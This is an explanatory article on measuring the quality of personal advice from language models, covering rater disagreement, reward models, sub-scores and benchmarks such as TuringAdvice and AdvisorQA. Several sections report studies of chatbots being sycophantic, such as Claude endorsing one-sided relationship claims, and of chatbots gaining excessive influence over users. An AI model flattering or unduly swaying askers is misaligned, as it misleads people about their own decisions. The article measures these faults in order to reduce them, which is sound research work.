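# Fine-grained metrics for evaluating subjective advice from language models

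## Subjective advice and the basic tools for scoring it

Subjective advice recommends what a person should do when more than one answer can be good and the choice depends partly on what that person values. Typical questions are whether to change careers, lend money to a brother or leave a partner. People have always asked friends and relatives these questions, and now they also ask chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. The companies and researchers behind these systems need a way to tell good advice from bad.

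Most evaluations end in an aggregate score, one number that combines everything good or bad about the advice. A fine-grained metric keeps at least some of the parts separate. It might give a reply one score for practicality and another for kindness, or show how each of two groups judged it instead of their average. The asker is the person who seeks the advice and will live with its results. The rater is the person who judges it, usually someone other than the asker and often a paid stranger.

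*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the clearest recent count of how often people want such advice. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It then used a classifier to find people asking what they specifically should do in their own lives ("Should I…?"), excluding requests for information or general opinions. About 6% of the conversations qualified.

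OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT use different categories. Practical guidance made up 28.1% of consumer messages in September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), but that category includes how-to advice and tutoring, such as help with an algebra problem. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) put a narrower category, relationships and personal reflection, at 1.9% of messages, though this doesn't obviously include questions about jobs or money. Even the narrower category amounts to roughly 50 million messages a day, since people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), from Microsoft, reported a clear rise in advice-seeking on personal topics among 37.5 million conversations with the Copilot assistant, but didn't give a share.

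### Facts, vague questions and mistaken raters

Advice is subjective when two people in the same circumstances, with the same facts, could reasonably choose differently because they care about different things. A factual question has the same answer for everybody. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, whereas a good training plan depends on the runner's goals and fitness. Advice can also depend on the person without being subjective. For example, the right dose of a medicine can vary with the patient's weight, but a pharmacist can still get it wrong.

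Some questions only look subjective because information is missing. An electrician and a machine-learning engineer would answer "What is a transformer?" differently, but a single follow-up question would establish which meaning is intended. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 3,580 questions from five test sets, and it labeled about 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous. The labels can overlap. For example, "What is the best team in the league?" is incomplete because it doesn't name the league, but naming the league would still leave it subjective because people mean different things by "best".

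They also tested how much disagreement between raters goes away when the missing information is supplied. For each vague question, they generated follow-up questions with answers (such as the budget for a trip to Switzerland and whether the person travels alone) and showed these to some of the raters who were comparing two replies. Agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points among human raters and by 3 to 10 among language models doing the same job. So missing information explains part of the disagreement, apparently a small part. Values don't necessarily explain the rest, since raters can also be careless or wrong.

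*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two large collections of human judgments, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters compared the same pairs of replies. Raters disagreed over which reply was better in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of disagreements that the researchers read, length was the most common reason, at 38% and 44%. An unclear request played a part in about a fifth. Factual mistakes or other plain errors in a reply played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other, presumably because some raters missed the error or thought it minor. These categories overlap, since one disagreement can have several causes. The requests were also of every sort, from recipes to arithmetic, so the proportions for personal advice may be quite different.

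*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and "signal" when it comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Both come from the same people, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies both preferences and errors as things a rater brings to the task. This makes them hard to tell apart, because a vote of six to four looks the same whichever of them produced it.

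Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, argue that disagreement alone does not establish subjectivity. They had 21 language models compare pairs of replies, both overall and on separate points. When two models picked different overall winners, they agreed on which reply was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Evidence can settle most questions of accuracy, so in many of the remaining cases one of the two models was probably mistaken. Agreement doesn't show that a question is factual, either. Ten raters who all think family comes before career will agree about a lot of advice, even though it still depends on values.

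### What an asker can rule out

Very little advice is entirely subjective. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, give the example of a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000. Recommending a five-seat car would be an error, but the choice between two suitable minivans is open. A firm requirement, such as the six seats, is a condition that the asker has stated, the advice must meet and someone can check. Any facts the advice relies on can also be checked, and the subjective part that remains is a trade-off.

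Questions people post online often involve trade-offs between values. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had a language model name the value behind each option. One person was torn between moving to a city (fulfillment) and staying in a small town (stability). On the careers forum, security often clashed with growth. The researchers then made three models choose between the two options in every dilemma, and all three consistently favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. No fact could show that preference to be mistaken, but it could still serve many askers badly, because people who put their families first would keep getting advice that suits somebody else. The size of the tilt in current systems is uncertain, because the three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5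 Flash) are old by now and had to pick an option without explanation, which is not how a chatbot normally gives advice.

Take an invented case of the same kind. Someone has an offer of a better-paid job in another city. Their mother is ill and lives near their present home. They write that remote work is ruled out, because the new employer does not allow it, and they ask a chatbot what they should do. Here are three replies:

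- **Reply A** is warm. It acknowledges how painful the choice is, tells the asker that neither decision would be a betrayal, and suggests talking to the mother before answering the employer. It offers few other steps.
- **Reply B** is a blunt plan. Ask the employer for two more weeks, find out what care the mother needs, set its cost against the rise in pay, ask who else in the family can help, and take the job if the sums work out.
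- **Reply C** suggests accepting the job and working remotely from the mother's house.

Replies A and B both belong to the acceptable set, the answers to a question that count as good enough. Which one is better depends on whether the asker has already thought of every step in B but can't face the decision, or has plenty of sympathy from friends but no plan. Reply C is not acceptable because it proposes something the asker has said is impossible, which is a flaw however one weighs career against family. A rater who skims the question might still like C best, since it would make the dilemma disappear. A reply that recognized the employer's rule and suggested asking for an exception would not have this flaw. Reply B could also contain a checkable error, for instance if it told the asker that the law obliges an employer to hold an offer open for a month.

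*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing whether a reply gives enough practical help to be acceptable. Its 230 scenarios vary whether the asker is in distress and whether some hard fact makes the obvious answer wrong. The job offer has both features, and in such cases Ariel and Laban expect a reply to acknowledge the emotion and also deal with the practical problem, so a reply that only comforts would fail. Reply A barely passes because it includes something the asker can do, though a strict rater could find that too little.

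In scenarios with distress and no such fact, Ariel and Laban treat empathy as the only goal and count unrequested problem-solving as the failure. The worst of the 18 models they tested failed this way in 41.9% of those scenarios. Someone who wrote only to say how torn they felt would have good reason to dislike reply B. Ariel and Laban wrote all the scenarios and did the main scoring themselves, so the standard is their own, but two outside raters who scored 191 of the replies mostly agreed with them.

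### Comparing words, asking people, asking models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare models. Scoring is easy when the questions have known answers. For longer texts such as translations, researchers have often used word overlap. They write a reference answer and count how many words or short runs of words it shares with the model's answer. BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known such measures.

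Word overlap is a poor way to score advice. If the reference answer is "You should take the job," the reply "You should not take the job" contains all five of its words but means the opposite. "Accept the offer" means the same as the reference but shares only "the". A better reference would not help much, because a single reference can't cover every good answer. If reply A were the reference, reply B would score badly even though it is also good. *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) points out that many pieces of advice may be equally helpful in a given situation, and there is rarely one correct answer to compare them with.

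In *AdvisorQA*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how much human answers to the same question differ. They collected questions and replies from a Reddit forum for everyday tips and computed the BLEU overlap among the replies to each question. The average was 0.23, on a scale where identical texts score 1. It was 0.26 in two collections of more factual questions, so overlap is commonly low when people write long answers, and only slightly lower for advice. A model that wrote exactly like one sensible person would therefore score poorly against another person's answer.

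The alternative is to ask people. They can rate each reply on a numerical scale. HelpSteer2, for example, had three to five raters score each reply's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. Such scores are easy to average, but a 4 from a generous rater may mean less than a 3 from a strict one. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the rater sees two replies and picks the better one. MultiPref had four raters compare each pair, and they could also call a tie or mark one reply as only slightly better.

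TuringAdvice is an early use of pairwise comparison to evaluate advice. Zellers and colleagues took 200 recent situations from Reddit and paid raters to compare a model's advice with the top-voted reply, without telling them which was which. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. A model as helpful as the top human reply would have won half the time. The best model of 2020, a version of Google's T5, won 14.5% of the time.

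When the researchers entered the reply with the second-most votes on Reddit as if a model had written it, it won 41% of its comparisons. Much of this human advice must still have been good, but a comparison produces a loser even when the asker could happily follow either reply. Zellers and colleagues partly made up for this by having raters say whether the losing advice was slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous. Raters called about 10% of the advice from OpenAI's GPT-3 dangerous, against 3% for T5, a difference that can't be inferred from the win rates.

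Human raters are slow and cost money, so language models now do much of this work. A judge model is a language model that receives the question, one or more replies and some instructions, and returns a score or a choice. Judge models make very large studies possible, and Cao and colleagues used them to run 182.7 million comparisons of single features of replies. Judge models also have faults, and one of the simplest is a tendency to favor whichever reply comes first (or second). Cao and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders, but the bias was so severe in two of their 21 judges that they had to leave those two out of one analysis.

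A reward model is more specialized. It is a model trained to predict which answer people prefer, and its output is a score for each reply. In the most widely used version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will choose reply A over reply B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If they are equal, A and B are equally likely to be preferred. If six people in ten prefer A, r_A should exceed r_B by about 0.4, and if nine in ten do, by about 2.2. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. Developers can then train a chatbot to write replies that score highly, so mistakes in the reward model can end up in the chatbot's advice.

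Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave gaps about as large for replies that had split the raters as for replies on which the raters agreed, even when the training data included every rater's vote and not just the majority's. In principle, a small gap would mark a question on which people are divided, but these models could give a six-to-four split between replies A and B as large a gap as a clear win.

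## What a single score leaves out

An aggregate score can combine judgments in four ways. It can sum over qualities, which are features of advice that a rater can judge separately, such as empathy or practicality. It can sum over the people who judge, over kinds of question, and over time, from the moment of reading to months later when the asker is living with the result. If s(q, p, k, t) is the score that person p gives for quality q on questions of kind k at time t, then in the simplest case the aggregate S is a weighted sum:

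$$S = \sum_q \sum_p \sum_k \sum_t w_q\, w_p\, w_k\, w_t\; s(q,p,k,t)$$

Each weight w sets how much a quality, person, kind of question or moment counts, and each of the four sets of weights adds up to 1. A benchmark has these weights even if nobody chose them. If raters judge a reply only once, right after reading it, that moment has a weight of 1 and the following months have a weight of 0.

A fine-grained metric skips at least one of the four sums and reports the parts separately, but it can still be coarse in the others. For example, if a table gives each model one score for career questions and another for family questions, a reader can find the model's weak topic but can't tell whether the advice was cold or vague, or whether half the raters thought it was fine.

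### Two qualities, one average

Suppose model X scores 5 out of 5 for empathy and 3 for practicality, and model Y scores 3 for empathy and 5 for practicality. Both average 4. If asked about the job offer far from the ill mother, X would tend to write warm replies like reply A, and Y would tend to write plans like reply B. Someone with sympathetic friends but no plan would do better with Y, which they could see from the separate scores but not from the average. The separate scores are still averages over different kinds of question, so X's 3 for practicality could mean middling suggestions on everything, or excellent ones about money and useless ones about family.

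*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found a similar trade-off in real advice from eight models, covering 600 questions and 12 languages other than English. It compared persona prompting, which tells a model to play a certain kind of person, with generating the advice in the native language. Personas often made the advice sound warmer but gave less help with following it, such as planning steps or solving problems along the way. The loss was largest for questions about friendship and the workplace.

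Improving one of the two qualities can also make the other worse. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising the asker more than the case deserves, separately from appropriate empathy. In one example, a team lead is frustrated about a missed deadline and suspects a colleague of causing the delay on purpose. A reply that calls the delay deliberate without evidence is sycophantic, while one that sticks to the evidence but ignores the frustration lacks empathy.

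The study used one language model to play the asker, pressing its case over five messages, and another to judge the whole conversation. It tested eight current models on 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy and 110 designed to test empathy, first with an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and then with one that told the models to put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in every model and made every model colder, although for three of them the increase in coldness could have been due to chance.

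Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the most. Its failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its failure rate for empathy rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A score for sycophancy alone would show only the improvement. Even an average of the two failure rates would show an improvement, from about 35% to about 25%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, brought the failure rates to 24.9% for sycophancy and 0.9% for empathy. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but it shows that most of the added empathy failures were avoidable.

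### Expert and crowd verdicts

Averaging over raters causes a different problem, because the result can depend on whom the researchers hired. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of replies. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined how often the two groups reached different verdicts.

Each group had only two people, so it had no majority when they disagreed, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 of 10,461 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements, only one group saw a tie. MT-Bench, a smaller collection, gave similar results when Jha compared the benchmark's authors with experts they had recruited. Their verdicts differed on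 30.5% of 246 comparable cases, and they chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

These figures reflect differences between individual raters as well as between experts and the public. Each side had only two raters, and two pairs of crowdworkers would sometimes pick opposite winners too. The figures also don't show which group was right, since experts may catch more errors but also have tastes of their own. The split could be larger or smaller for personal advice alone.

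This disagreement didn't show in the ranking of models. Both collections compare six models, and in each, experts and the crowd ranked all six in the same order. Reversals can cancel out. If experts move 100 wins from one model to another and 100 wins back, both models keep their totals. The reversals here didn't cancel completely, as models' win rates with the crowd ranged from 2.1 percentage points lower to 2.8 points higher than with the experts. The order stayed the same partly because most of the six models were further apart than that. Two were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculated that this pair had a 38% chance of trading places.

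A change of raters is more likely to alter a longer ranking, because neighboring models have closer win rates. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the probability that at least one would move to a different rank would be 0.86. With twenty models, it would be 0.9997. This calculation assumes that each model's shift is independent and roughly follows a bell curve, and six models are barely enough to test that. The probabilities also include swaps lower in the ranking, such as between eleventh and twelfth place, so they don't mean that the top model is in doubt.

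The stable ranking does not help anyone who uses the individual verdicts. A reward model learns from verdicts on single pairs of replies, and developers check judge models against such verdicts. Jha tested three judge models and found that each agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge model's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans rated the replies. Neither group includes the person who asked for advice, whose view of the two replies could differ from theirs.

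### Sycophancy by topic

Anthropic's guidance study shows how much an average over topics can hide. The company sorted roughly 38,000 guidance conversations into nine domains, including health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). An automatic classifier then checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

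The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points (0.12 × 0.25). Spirituality made up less than 5%, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), so it contributed less than 2 points. The other topics made up more than four-fifths of the conversations and contributed the remaining points, a little over 4, so their average rate was about 5%. The overall rate was therefore nearly twice the average for the other topics and far below the rates for relationships and spirituality.

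Which topic needs attention first depends on whether one looks at the rate of sycophancy or the number of sycophantic conversations. Requests for tarot readings had the highest rate, but relationships produced the most sycophantic conversations, and Anthropic chose to work on those. Neither figure measures the harm a bad answer could do. ThePrint also reports that the company rated 94% of legal questions as high-stakes or extremely high-stakes, so even a low failure rate there could matter a great deal.

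Anthropic linked Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to pushback. People objected to what Claude had told them in 21% of these conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback has the same effect on every topic, it can't be the main explanation. Six more conversations per hundred with pushback, each with a 9-point higher risk of sycophancy, would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point, and the relationship rate was 16 points above the overall rate. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else about those conversations matters more. One possible factor, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude hears only one side.

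The company then used these findings in training. It collected the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic conversations about relationships around them. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the company's written principles for Claude's behavior.

Anthropic stress-tested the resulting models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Each new model received part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, and then had to continue. This is difficult because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has already written. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as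 its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell across the other domains.

The drop is encouraging, but Anthropic can't say how much of it came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. The choice of conversations may also favor the new models, because some of the earlier failures were probably one-off slips or classifier mistakes that a fresh attempt would avoid even without better training. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of the classifier's decisions by hand. The stress test deliberately uses hard cases, so its rates can't be compared with the 9% from ordinary use.

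Still, the difference between topics is probably not specific to Claude or to the spring of 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.1. For both sycophancy and empathy, they found the most failures in conversations about family and friends and the fewest in those about science and technology.

### Ratings after the chat

People usually rate advice minutes after reading it, when nobody can know how things will turn out. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with a decision people made in the same session. Participants chose how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion.

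People rated ChatGPT's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than the human advice, a large gap, and also found it more convincing and trustworthy. Yet people gave £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. There is no correct amount to give, so an unchanged decision doesn't mean the advice was poor. But the ratings alone would have suggested that ChatGPT's advice was far more influential than the human advice, and the experiment found no sign of that.

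Users can also change their minds after rating a conversation. In January 2026, Anthropic and researchers from the University of Toronto published a study of conversations in which a chatbot gained excessive influence over a user. Tech Digest reports that in many cases users first rated these conversations positively and later expressed regret. A score recorded on the day of the conversation would have counted those cases as successes.

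Each of these studies keeps something separate that the others combine or leave out:

| Study | Qualities | People | Kinds of question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Sycophancy and empathy apart | One judge model | Six domains | One conversation |
| Jha | One overall preference | Experts and crowd apart | Combined | At reading |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy only | One automatic classifier | Nine domains | One conversation |
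| Maier and colleagues | Several ratings apart | Average of the people advised | One decision | Rating and decision, same session |

### When one number is enough

Statisticians have argued about the same problem in comparing countries, where an index may combine income, schooling and health. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) says that a single index is easier to interpret than many separate figures and makes progress over time easier to follow, but warns that it may disguise serious failings in some dimensions. Critics of such indexes object mainly to the weights, which they consider arbitrary.

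A single score is enough for some decisions about advice. If one model does better than another on every quality, with every group of raters and on every topic, it gets the higher total under any set of positive weights, so a developer choosing between the two needs only the total. Someone who wanted the best of Jha's six models would have picked the same one from either group's votes. A developer can also track a single score with little effort and look further if it drops sharply after an update.

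An aggregate score is usually steadier than finer-grained scores because it rests on more judgments. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their tests, the sycophancy rates, based on 390 scenarios, moved by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the empathy rates, based on 110, moved by 4 to 11. Dividing those 110 scenarios among six domains would leave about 18 in each, so one changed verdict would move a domain's rate by more than 5 points.

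Subscores don't necessarily measure different abilities. They are common: *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, records subscores for 363 entries and none for 91. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested whether subject subscores measure different abilities. They gave 29 models 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions in eight subject areas. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the main variation in the answers, compared with 3.1% by chance in simulations where the models had only one general ability. The study could have missed small differences between subjects, but it gives little support to the idea that a model's chemistry score measures a separate skill.

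Two models with similar total scores can succeed on different questions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, where the totals of one such pair differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761. A useful way to divide the questions may not follow their subject labels. For example, part of a model's score can come from a tendency to do better on questions where a particular answer is correct.

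Educational testing has a rule for deciding when a subscore is worth reporting. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, set two conditions: the subscore must be reliable, meaning that it would come out much the same on a repeat of the test, and it must contain information that the rest of the test lacks. They estimate its value as

$$V = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2$$

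where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for measurement error. A subscore adds something if V is above 1. Take an empathy score with a reliability of 0.8. If its correlation with the rest of the evaluation is 0.9, V is about 0.96 and the total would do as well. If the correlation is 0.5, V is about 1.22 and the separate score is worth having.

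The coefficients come from simulated exams, so they may not carry over exactly to language models. Many subscores on real exams fail the test, and Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, concluded that subscores must meet strict standards of reliability and correlation to add value. Subscores may suit advice better than academic knowledge, because abilities in chemistry and physics tend to rise together, whereas the accuracy prompt improved one quality of advice and damaged another.

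### What a fine-grained measure must report

The evidence so far suggests seven requirements for a measure of advice, each of which researchers can test:

1. It reports qualities separately, and each score is reliable and adds information that the total lacks. If empathy and practicality always rise and fall together, one score will do.
2. It reports how the raters divided and who they were, as well as which reply won. Fresh raters from the same group should divide in about the same way, or the split may be mostly chance.
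3. It reports results by kind of question, along with how common each kind is. The differences between topics should survive a new sample of questions.
4. It reports what happened to at least some askers later, separately from their first ratings. If first ratings turn out to predict the later results well, this costly step becomes unnecessary.
5. It reports factual errors and breaches of firm requirements separately, so that a pleasant tone can't make up for them. Reply C, which proposes remote work to someone who has ruled it out, is a simple test: it should fail however much raters like it.
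6. It shows whether a reply that lost a comparison was still good enough to belong to the acceptable set. Replies A and B should both pass.
7. It gives a margin of error for every part, since each part rests on fewer judgments than the total. Repeating the evaluation should give results within that margin about as often as the margin implies.

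## How benchmarks turn majority votes into a helpfulness score

A majority-preference benchmark treats the advice that most people voted for as the best. The votes can come from paid raters who compare two replies at a time, or from online forum members who vote replies up or down. TuringAdvice, the 2020 benchmark that compares a model's advice with the top-voted reply on Reddit, uses both kinds of vote. AdvisorQA uses forum votes to train a scoring model, which then grades new advice without further human help.

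### Beating the top-voted reply

Zellers and colleagues wanted to test models on problems that could not have been in their training data. For each round of TuringAdvice, they drew 200 popular posts, between 36 hours and two weeks old, from ten Reddit forums, including ones for relationship, legal and technical advice. They left out posts about assault, suicide and abuse. They paid raters to judge the models' advice, at a cost of roughly $400 per model. Posting the advice on Reddit and counting its votes would have been the most direct test, but they ruled it out because someone with a real problem might have followed a machine's bad advice, believing a person had written it.

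In 2020 no model came close to passing, which required winning half of its comparisons. T5 did best, winning 14.5% after training on about 600,000 replies from the same forums. GPT-3, a much larger model that the researchers could prompt but not train, won 4%, as did a simple search program that found the most similar old post and copied its top reply.

GPT-3 and the search program had the same win rate but failed in different ways. Raters thought that 33% of GPT-3's advice would never help anybody, compared with about 10% of the search program's. This difference was visible because raters answered a follow-up question after labeling the losing advice slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous. If they called it slightly helpful, they said whether the main problem was its meaning or its writing. Otherwise, they said whether it might help in some other situation.

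For example, a worker in New Jersey posted to ask whether an employer could forbid eating indoors during a shift from 4 p.m. to midnight. The search program returned a reply about consent and heavy drinking, which was useless here but might have been sensible advice for the person who originally received it. GPT-3 contradicted itself and mentioned a restaurant the worker had never described.

The scores also depended on how careful the raters were. In an earlier round, in February 2020, T5 won only 9%. Zellers and colleagues loosened the entry test for raters between the rounds, and they suspected that this added random error. A rater who clicks at random will pick a weak model about half the time, so careless rating pushes a low score up toward 50%. However, the margins of error for the two rounds overlap, so the rise could be chance.

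These results are now out of date. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with newer models on 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post was paired with its top-voted reply, another well-voted reply, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, coaching or human resources, and did not know who had written each reply. The raters ranked both models' replies above both human ones.

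Some of these posts may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test for GPT-4o on 20 posts from November 2025, with three of themselves as raters. GPT-4o beat the top-voted reply again. The orderly plans chatbots tend to write probably suit questions about self-discipline, and the gap might be smaller for a family quarrel. But on this forum, even models that are no longer current beat the top-voted reply, a standard T5 fell far short of.

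Researchers still use the top-voted reply as a baseline. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared model advice with it on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum, but warned that votes there favor directness and moral certainty. If most current models beat the top-voted reply, a benchmark built on it will also be worse at telling them apart.

### The questions and votes in AdvisorQA

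TuringAdvice requires new human judgments for every model. Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid this with AdvisorQA, which they presented in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They also worried that a handful of hired raters would impose their own tastes on questions with no single right answer, so they learned from the votes of a very large forum.

AdvisorQA contains 10,350 questions, averaging 75 words each. Most come from LifeProTips, a Reddit forum with millions of members who share everyday tips. The average thread has 8.9 replies and 164.2 upvotes across them. The top reply gets 71.4 upvotes and the second about 32, which leaves around 60 for the other seven or so. A few votes can therefore reorder the replies at the bottom of a thread much more easily than those at the top.

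In one thread, someone asks how to learn to wake up to an alarm after sleeping through one for 20 minutes. The reply with 68 votes recommends a very loud alarm clock that also shakes the mattress, or an app that rings during light sleep. A suggestion to drink plenty of water before bed has 10 votes. A reply with one vote says that teenagers grow out of the problem, and a reply with none says to just get up. The votes in this thread seem to track usefulness well, although Kim and colleagues chose it to illustrate that.

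The questions divide into 9,350 for training and 1,000 for testing. Of the training questions, 8,000 come from LifeProTips and 1,350 from UnethicalLifeProTips, a sister forum whose rules allow only unethical tips. Kim and colleagues included the questions from UnethicalLifeProTips because unethical advice can be helpful to the person who asked for it, and they wanted other researchers to work on making models more helpful without also teaching them to cheat and deceive.

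Each test question comes with four human replies. To evaluate a chatbot, the researchers have it answer the question, and the scoring model rates all five replies. The chatbot's result on that question is its rank among the five. If the human replies scored 1.4, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 and the chatbot's reply scored 1.0, the chatbot would rank second.

### From an order of replies to a score

The scoring model learns from the order in which the votes put the replies. It uses the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists. If the replies are numbered from most to least voted and h_k is the score of reply k, the probability of that order is

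$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{h_i}}$$

The formula describes a series of choices in which someone picks the best of all K replies, then the best of those that remain, and so on until none are left. At each step, a reply's chance of being picked is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all remaining replies, including itself.

Suppose three replies have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first reply ranks first with a probability of 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. If it does, the second reply ranks next with a probability of 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, which leaves the third reply last. The order 1-2-3 therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49, and the reverse order has a probability of 0.02. If all three scores were equal, each of the six possible orders would have a probability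 of 0.17. Training adjusts the scores to make the orders found on the forum as probable as possible.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so three excellent replies could receive the same scores as three useless ones. Training never sets a score at which a reply counts as good enough, and a reply's rank among five doesn't show whether it is good enough either. Replies A and B to the job-offer question are both acceptable, but a ranking would have to place one below the other.

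The order also leaves out the size of each win. A win of 68 votes to 10 has the same effect on training as a win of 33 to 32. Kim and colleagues preferred to use only the order because they considered the vote counts noisy. Scores can still come out close if two styles of advice win about equally often over many threads, but the training data doesn't show when voters on a single thread were almost evenly split.

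### How well the scores predict the votes

Kim and colleagues trained several versions of the scoring model, all built on Pythia, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). The versions differed in how many replies per thread they learned to rank. The researchers then tested whether each version could predict the votes in the test threads, and compared it with general-purpose models not trained on AdvisorQA.

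One of their measures is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). It gives a method credit for placing replies with many votes near the top of a list, with less credit for each step down. It then divides the total by the most credit any order could earn, so a perfect order scores 1. The other, simpler measure is how often the method picks the reply with more votes when given two from the same thread.

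| Method | NDCG, top five places | First vs. second reply | First vs. last reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.529 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| InternLM2 (general reward model) | 0.606 | 53.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.614 | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| Vote-trained model, top two replies | 0.602 | 52.5% | 66.4% |
| Vote-trained model, top five replies | 0.625 | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Human raters | not tested | 66.7% | 83.3% |

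The version trained on the top five replies was best at telling the top reply from the second, and Kim and colleagues used it for the rest of their work. Training on every reply in the thread gave slightly worse results, which they attributed to noise among the late replies that few people see.

The vote-trained model's lead over GPT-4-Turbo is small, at 3.5 percentage points on the first-against-second comparison and 0.3 points on first against last. If each percentage is based on all 1,000 test threads, chance could move it by about 3 points either way, so even the 3.5-point lead is at the edge of what chance could produce. The researchers also picked this version as the best of five, which slightly inflates its results. The stronger argument for the model is that it is far smaller than GPT-4-Turbo, so it takes little compute to run repeatedly when training a chatbot.

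The human figures come from ten people recruited through a university's online community, who judged 300 samples. They failed to tell the most popular reply from the least popular about one time in six, compared with one in three for the models. That gap matters more than the one between the two models, because a vote-trained score that can't reliably spot the least popular reply in a thread is weak evidence about any single piece of advice.

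Averages over 1,000 questions are more trustworthy because random errors largely cancel, but consistent errors remain. For example, if the scorer rates a certain tone too highly, every chatbot with that tone will benefit on every question. The test in the table can't rule this out for chatbots because it used only human replies, while the benchmark scores machine-written ones.

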